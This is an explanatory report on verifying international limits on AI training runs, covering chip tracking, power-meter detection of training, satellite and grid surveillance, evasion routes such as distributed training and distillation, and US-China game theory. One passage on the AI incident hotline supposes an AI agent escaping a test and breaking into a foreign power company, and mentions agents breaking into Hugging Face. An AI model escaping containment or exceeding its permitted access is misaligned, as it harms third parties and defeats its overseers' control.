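To enforce a law or treaty that forbids some training runs, somebody has to be able to find those runs and stop them. Finding them requires verification, which means checking that the parties to a rule are following it. By late 2026 governments were using some of the necessary tools to control chip exports, but nobody was using them to enforce a limit on training.

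### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The lowest limit in the main proposals for a ban is 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 spends part of a run waiting for data, so a developer may get only 40% of its full speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run then needs

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds,

which is about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish in 29 days, and 10,000 in about three. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need about five years, instead of two at full speed.

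A strict limit on the size of training runs is harder to enforce than a loose one, because smaller runs are easier to hide. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 of them draw 26 kilowatts including cooling, so a thousand would draw about 1.6 megawatts, as much as 1,300 American homes. Many companies could buy and power that many chips. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 500 times as many chip-days and be far harder to hide.

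| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that never reach a registered owner | Chips sold before tracking began | Proposed |
| Location checks by signal delay | Chips that have left their approved region | Chips in transit or in storage | Demonstrated |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing, extra or altered chips | What the chips computed before the visit | In use for export controls |
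| Records of chip use | Large jobs that customers run openly | False records and privately owned chips | Cloud companies keep them for business reasons |
| Power meters at data centres | The rhythm of a training run | Some disguised runs | Tested in simulation |
| Devices on chips or network cables | What chips are computing | Chips whose owner has defeated the device | Mostly designs and prototypes |
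| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Most sites below about 10,000 H100s | In use |
| Electricity-grid data | Small sites with a constant load | Sites that share a meter with a larger user | Utilities use it against theft |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects of any size | Small, loyal groups | In use for other purposes |

### Following the chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record every new chip and follow it to its owner. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

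Tracking new chips leaves out the millions already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. About a thousand of those would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The United States already tries to check where exported chips end up. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate visits to data centres as highly effective but costly, and checks of shipping documents as weak, because people can forge them. Visits can also fail, so inspectors need to test machines as well as count them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included showing inspectors replica servers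 that did not work.

A cheaper method limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it to answer from another machine. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. A bill called the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. A House committee had approved a version by July 2026. That month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website,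 reported that the Senate might add the bill to its annual defence legislation.

### Checking what known data centres are doing

An inspector who has found a thousand chips still has to learn what they are being used for. The surest way to rule out forbidden training is to disconnect the chips and keep monitoring them, which requires no new technology but also stops every lawful use.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a less drastic approach called compute accounting. A data centre's operator declares every job run there and shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden one. The accounts have to be very accurate, because a data centre with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and 1% of that, 30,000 chip-days, is enough for an entire training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

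Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), but a dishonest operator could falsify the records. To check, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared jobs and compare the results. They would need computers that rival governments all trusted to protect company secrets, and nobody has built any.

Power meters offer evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which takes less power. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control. Five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false alarm in 1% of cases. The best disguise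 they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small training experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

These figures are encouraging, but the detection rates come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has repeated the test at a real one. Other kinds of computing with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

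Another option is to make known chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that training requires. Existing equipment would need only minor changes.

The most informative methods are the least ready for use. Devices on network cables could record everything that passes between chips, but the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is only schematic. Chips could also keep secure logs of their own work. Some already have security features to build on, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could get round such systems until much more research is done. Barnett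 writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the technology still has to "advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations". Until it does, governments would have to rely on more intrusive inspections.

### Looking for secret data centres

Large data centres are easy to recognise from above by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a test in which an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that size. The paper explains that a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel.

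A month-long training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could take place in a building that satellite surveillance would miss. A run as large as Grok 4's would need about 20,000 chips even if it lasted two years, so a single site housing them all would probably be visible.

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. Sixteen chips use about as much power as 20 homes, and they use it day and night, unlike a shop or an office. Utilities already find loads of that size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were each stealing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts, by Parshall's estimate. The power company compared readings along its lines and cut the theft by more than 80%.

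Chips that share a meter with a much larger user are harder to find. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States where 16 chips could share a meter this way, and suggests inspecting a random sample. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 130 of these places. Inspectors who visited fewer than 3,000 places a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites in use. This seems feasible, since American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

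Smaller runs are harder to find. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two or three of these places, so inspectors would have to visit between 74,000 and 91,000 a year for the same chance of success. Parshall also assumes that the grid data are accurate and does not consider people who generate their own power. Those assumptions are reasonable for a government looking for lawbreakers at home, but a government hiding its own project could falsify the data.

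People may be the best source of information on a government project. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so a site with 1,000 chips would need more than one a week. Electricians and network engineers might also notice the project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests measures including secure channels for whistleblowers, rewards, and asylum for them and their families. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to encourage reports of illegal chip exports in a similar way, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

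Evaluators embedded in AI companies could also report violations, but only at known companies. For other sites, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so it is hard to know whether a great power would comply.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

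Under nuclear safeguards, countries declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras to make sure none goes missing. Compute accounting works in much the same way, and both can miss what a country doesn't declare.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha. They normally went only to the places where Iraq had declared material, and when they checked that material they found nothing wrong. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Western intelligence agencies had missed much of it too.

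In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need similar powers from the start, because accurate records from every declared data centre would not rule out undeclared ones.

AI inspectors would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because fewer companies make the technology they would need to track. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each product on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors find years later by wiping surfaces, while a training run leaves no comparable trace in the building. Its product is a file that somebody could carry out on a portable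 drive.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would need only 1/27 as much after three years, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand chips could then train it in 26 hours instead of 29 days.

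The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the analysis found a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

Newer estimates are higher and even less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the older estimate, his includes post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure just above his range.

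The table applies different rates to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The lowest rate is Parshall's assumption for a world that restricts AI research.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Hardware needed after three years | Time until 16 chips could train the model in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 300 chips for 29 days | 10 years |
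| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 125 chips for 29 days | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 37 chips for 29 days | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ FLOP | 1 chip for 29 days | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 chip for 6 hours | 1.1 years |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements help large runs much more than small ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. So someone with one chip may be unable to repeat what a large company did three years earlier.

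Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would mean monitoring smaller groups of chips and more of their owners. The last column shows that this could continue for roughly one to ten years before the relevant training fitted on a cluster too small to register. A compute limit could therefore hold for decades only if governments also nearly stopped the research.

### Ways round a limit on training

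Secret research would be even harder to find than secret training. Scher cites a finding that developers could have used fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half the new methods in two leading models. Some ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually want more chips to test its ideas at larger scale. But if AI systems were doing most of the group's work by then, interviewing human researchers would reveal less.

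Limits on training also do not cover inference, which is running a trained model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If letting an existing model compute for longer made it dangerous, governments would have to monitor small clusters too.

Developers can spread a training run over many sites that exchange results only occasionally. Each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a limit on memory makes this harder. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP spread over 16-chip sites would need about 1,300 sites without a memory limit and almost 34,000 with the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would raise the number only from 13 to 15.

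A developer can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho mentions an early case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the original's abilities and used 3% of the compute. A ban on new training would not prevent distillation while strong models remained available to the public, although companies could watch for customers who collected outputs on a large scale.

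The most serious failure would be the release or theft of a dangerous model's weights. Nobody could recall the copies, and anyone with a small cluster could run them. A government also could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing one afterwards. This is a strong argument for checking before and during training, whichever body does it.

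### Responding to a violation

Within one country, a regulator can fine a company, cut off its access to chips or cloud computing, and prosecute its managers. A country that breaks an agreement is harder to punish. Other members could refuse to sell it chips, which would hurt because there are so few suppliers, but the chips it already had would keep working. Wider trade sanctions would add economic pressure, but usually over months or years, while 10,000 chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in three days.

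Penalties can still deter people if they expect to be caught. In the simple model that Parshall uses, a rational actor cheats only if the chance of being caught is below

gain / (gain + penalty).

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain and the penalty are equally large. The chance has to be 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty, and 99% if it is 99 times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a lasting military advantage might consider the gain larger than any sanction. No realistic system of inspections would then be enough to deter it, so members would have to be able to stop the training run itself.

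They might do so by sabotaging the data centre's computers or power supply, or by attacking the centre itself. Barnett and Scher doubt that a standoff based on such threats would be stable. Each country would have to see its rivals' projects clearly enough to know when to act, and be able to damage them. A country that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its chips or protect them better, which would make other countries more suspicious. Sabotage could also lead to retaliation and then to war.

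False alarms add to the danger. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors applied it every day to 1,000 compliant data centres, they would get about one false alarm a day. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to an inspection, but not if it leads to sanctions or an airstrike. An agreement should therefore state what evidence would justify each response, and allow an accused country to clear itself quickly by admitting inspectors.

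The accusers also have to be willing to believe what the inspectors find. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly on the claim that it had revived its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors had been back in the country for months and had reported no evidence of this. American investigators found none after the invasion either.

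## How the three models compare

Anyone who tries to apply safety requirements, a moratorium or a single international project soon needs parts of the other two.

### Why none of them works alone

A safety requirement that no developer can meet is in effect a moratorium, and that could easily happen. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* points out that becoming 80% confident that a system is safe may be much easier than becoming very confident. For a regulator who is 80% confident, cutting the remaining risk from 20% to 1% would take evidence about 25 times more likely to appear if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. Cutting it to 1 in 100,000, the threshold Wasil and colleagues suggest for loss of control, would take evidence about 25,000 times more likely. By comparison, if a test exposes half of all dangerous systems, a safe system is only twice as likely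 to pass it as a dangerous one.

A moratorium needs a safety standard that determines when it can end. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could resume them because they had agreed on how to match containment to risk. A ban on frontier AI would be permanent in practice if governments couldn't say what evidence would persuade them to lift it.

An international laboratory with exclusive rights to develop frontier AI needs a ban on that work elsewhere and safety requirements for its own training runs. CERN never needed such a ban, and the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed for lack of agreement to one. Miotti is unusual in stating both needs openly.

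The three models differ mainly in who must wait for evidence of safety and who may gather it. Whichever model governments choose, it is useful to decide what evidence would be sufficient and to learn how to check what data centres are being used for.

### Four ways things could go wrong

| | Safety requirements | Moratorium | International project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can show safety for ten years | A ban if the regulator holds firm, a formality if it gives in | Works as intended at first, but a compute limit weakens every year | Best placed to learn, but under pressure to build |
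| One major state stays out | Still prevents some mistakes at home | Mostly changes who builds first | Becomes one side of a race |
| Dangerous AI becomes cheap to train | Too many developers to license | Lasts only with limits on research and small clusters | Loses its monopoly, but may help with defence |
| The authority is wrong or captured | Approves a dangerous system; another country may still refuse it | Lasts too long or ends too soon | Nobody outside knows enough to object |

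A regulator enforcing safety requirements could struggle to keep refusing approval for ten years. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after less than three, before it had to stop anything. A moratorium would put the refusal into law, but better algorithms would undermine it by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute fell threefold each year, it would fall 59,000-fold in ten years, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would shrink to one that a single H100 chip could complete in about half a day. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the total would be only 58-fold. Even if the threefold figure is too pessimistic, a ten-year ban would have to restrict research as well as training. An international laboratory would have one advantage over the other two models, since its staff could study systems that were off limits to everyone else.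 But it would also have spent tens of billions of dollars by then, and its members would expect a return on that money.

If a major state refuses to take part, a country that licenses its own developers still gets some protection from their mistakes, but not from an AI system that escapes control abroad, which could easily cross borders. A moratorium without the United States or China would achieve very little. An international project without China might even make things worse, which is why Forethought lists racing or conflict among the risks of its own design.

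None of the three models would work for long if dangerous AI became cheap to build. A licensing office can examine a handful of applications, but not thousands, and people who meant harm wouldn't apply. A moratorium that also restricted research would probably delay cheap dangerous AI the longest. But once it arrived, the world might be better off if a licensed company or an international laboratory had more capable AI to find and repair weaknesses, which is a fair argument against a long ban.

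The models differ most in the last case. A licensing regulator that gives in to industry, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before the Fukushima accident, may approve a dangerous system, but a regulator in another country can reach a different conclusion. The most likely mistake under a moratorium is to keep it too long, which would delay cures and economic growth but would not itself be a catastrophe. Ending it too soon would be more dangerous, because chips and ideas would have accumulated in the meantime. An exclusive laboratory would judge the safety of its own work, as CERN did with its collider, and no other laboratory would know enough to contradict it. Anyone who gained control of its leadership would also control the most capable AI in the world.

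### When holding back makes sense

Whether a major state would stay out depends on what it expects to gain. Many people describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds something similar in a model of the United States and China. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other if they play only once.

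*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that this depends on how dangerous the technology is. Its reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Say that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 10 points, losing it costs 10, and a loss of control costs both sides 90. If nobody builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. With a 5% risk that the winner loses control, a developer that builds while its rival holds back can expect

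0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points.

The table gives one side's expected points for each combination, at two levels of risk.

| | 5% risk, rival holds back | 5% risk, rival builds | 20% risk, rival holds back | 20% risk, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At 5%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and an agreement would need penalties. At 20%, building is better only if the rival is building too, so neither side has a reason to cheat if each is sure the other is holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think a stag hunt describes competition between the United States and China better than a race does.

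With these numbers, the switch comes at a risk of 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%. It would come at 1% for someone who thought losing control was 99 times as bad as winning is good, and at 50% for someone who thought the two were equal in size. A leader might hold the second view because, as a reader of the post observes, they might hope that superintelligence will save them personally from ageing and death.

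Above the switch point, each side still has to decide whether it trusts the other, and the same numbers determine how confident it needs to be.

| Risk of losing control, as each side sees it | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
| 12% | About 81% |
| 20% | About 44% |
| 50% | About 11% |

Verification can therefore be quite poor if both governments are badly frightened, but it has to be good if they are only fairly worried.

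The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the less worried one gains 5 points by cheating, and its rival, knowing this, will not hold back either. A large enough penalty would solve the problem if inspectors were likely to catch cheats. Evidence that changed the less worried government's mind would also solve it, so the two countries have a good reason to share research on how AI systems misbehave.

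In this example, holding back alone is always a mistake, but only because the post assumes that a race is no more dangerous than a single careful builder. If a single builder creates a 20% risk and a race raises it above about 29%, a country does better by holding back even if its rival goes ahead. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on how much danger a second competitor adds, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

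*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed game in which one country can be ahead. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A clear leader may find it sensible to pause, but the country behind still sees a chance to overtake. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive to both. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests, but concede that the room for one "currently appears limited". Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, so the concession is somewhat more credible.

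### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

In Washington, the most common objection to all three models is that China would continue developing frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If the first country to reach superintelligence gains a lasting military advantage, coming second to an authoritarian government could be an irreversible disaster.

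Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing is also dangerous, because America might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it built. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side may misjudge its strength. A government that feared AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might also be quick to use them in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power, but leaders might act on the fear anyway. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, by racing, America could create the competitor it meant to beat. Alibaba's plan is only weak evidence against this view, since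 a company's ambitions are not necessarily its government's.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that abandoning safety rules does not give a country a lasting lead. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a country with such a short lead could also lose it quickly by slowing down, so the argument supports light precautions better than burdensome ones. Abiri also draws on experience with environmental standards to argue that well-designed rules often help innovation. That may be true of clear reporting duties, but a rule that can stop a training run is a much larger burden.

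America's lead in chips looks more durable than its lead in AI models, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he is not a neutral judge of his own government's policy. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get a licence for is the H200, a step below the best. Also in November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese customers remotely renting chips in other countries. If progress increasingly depends on computing power for automated research, chip controls would limit how fast China could take advantage of an American slowdown.

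The worry about China is therefore a strong objection to a long American halt that China doesn't join, but a weak one to licensing, better security or a delay of a few months.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government supports any of the three models. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. President Xi Jinping sounds more cautious. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts his remark that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears for humanity. But Xi's remark doesn't commit China to limiting any training run.

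At that summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a hotline for AI incidents. They might need the hotline if, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing would then have to decide quickly whether it was an attack.

The hotline is not yet ready to handle that call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

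Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary of the plans did not mention this. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

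These agreements do not limit anyone's training runs, and Bessent insists that the competition will continue. The exchange on testing could matter most if it happens, because an international safety standard would need tests that both countries trust. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Voters and investors

American voters are more willing than their government to slow AI development. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this result. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

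These poll answers support a safety requirement at least as much as a ban. People also give up nothing by answering this way, and pollsters rarely ask whether they would accept a smaller pension or go without a better version of the AI they use at work.

The effect on pensions is a real concern. In July 2026, roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If a new law cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10% even if no other share moved. Investors have paid for data centres in the hope of selling far more capable AI than today's, which a moratorium would forbid indefinitely. Under safety requirements they could still hope for approval, so they would resist less, but the money at stake would also create a constant temptation to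 weaken the standard.

An exclusive international project would have to buy out the companies, hire them or put them out of business. Forethought would let companies buy shares in its project, partly to win them over. It also suggests that allies could pressure the United States to join, for example by withholding the Dutch machines needed to make advanced chips. Forethought admits that many such threats look far-fetched today. It works out the details mainly in case an event suddenly changes the political mood.

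### What one country can do alone

The United States could do much without China's consent. Congress could require licences for frontier training, let a regulator block dangerous models, put evaluators inside AI companies and require the companies to protect their model weights. It could also cap the compute used for AI research or impose a waiting period on new models, for as long as America's lead allowed. Because the leading developers are mostly American, these laws would cover much of the world's frontier AI. Britain and the European Union have less reach because they can restrict what companies sell or build on their territory but can't regulate training runs in the United States.

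A country can also slow down on its own to start negotiations, as in the plan Lifland favours. If the talks failed, he would look for ways to slow China down as well. The plan requires knowing how long the American lead is, and a government that overestimated it would find out too late. The AI Futures Project recommends moving from a domestic slowdown to an international one as early as possible.

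Any measure meant to outlast the American lead requires both the United States and China. This applies to a moratorium of several years, limits on research, and a laboratory with a real monopoly. Effective pressure on other countries also requires both, because a developer shut out by one could turn to the other for chips.

The two governments could start much smaller. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The governments could agree on what counts as an incident, then each let the other's engineers test a power meter at one ordinary data centre. This would show whether the method works outside a simulation, and neither government would have to stop a training run.
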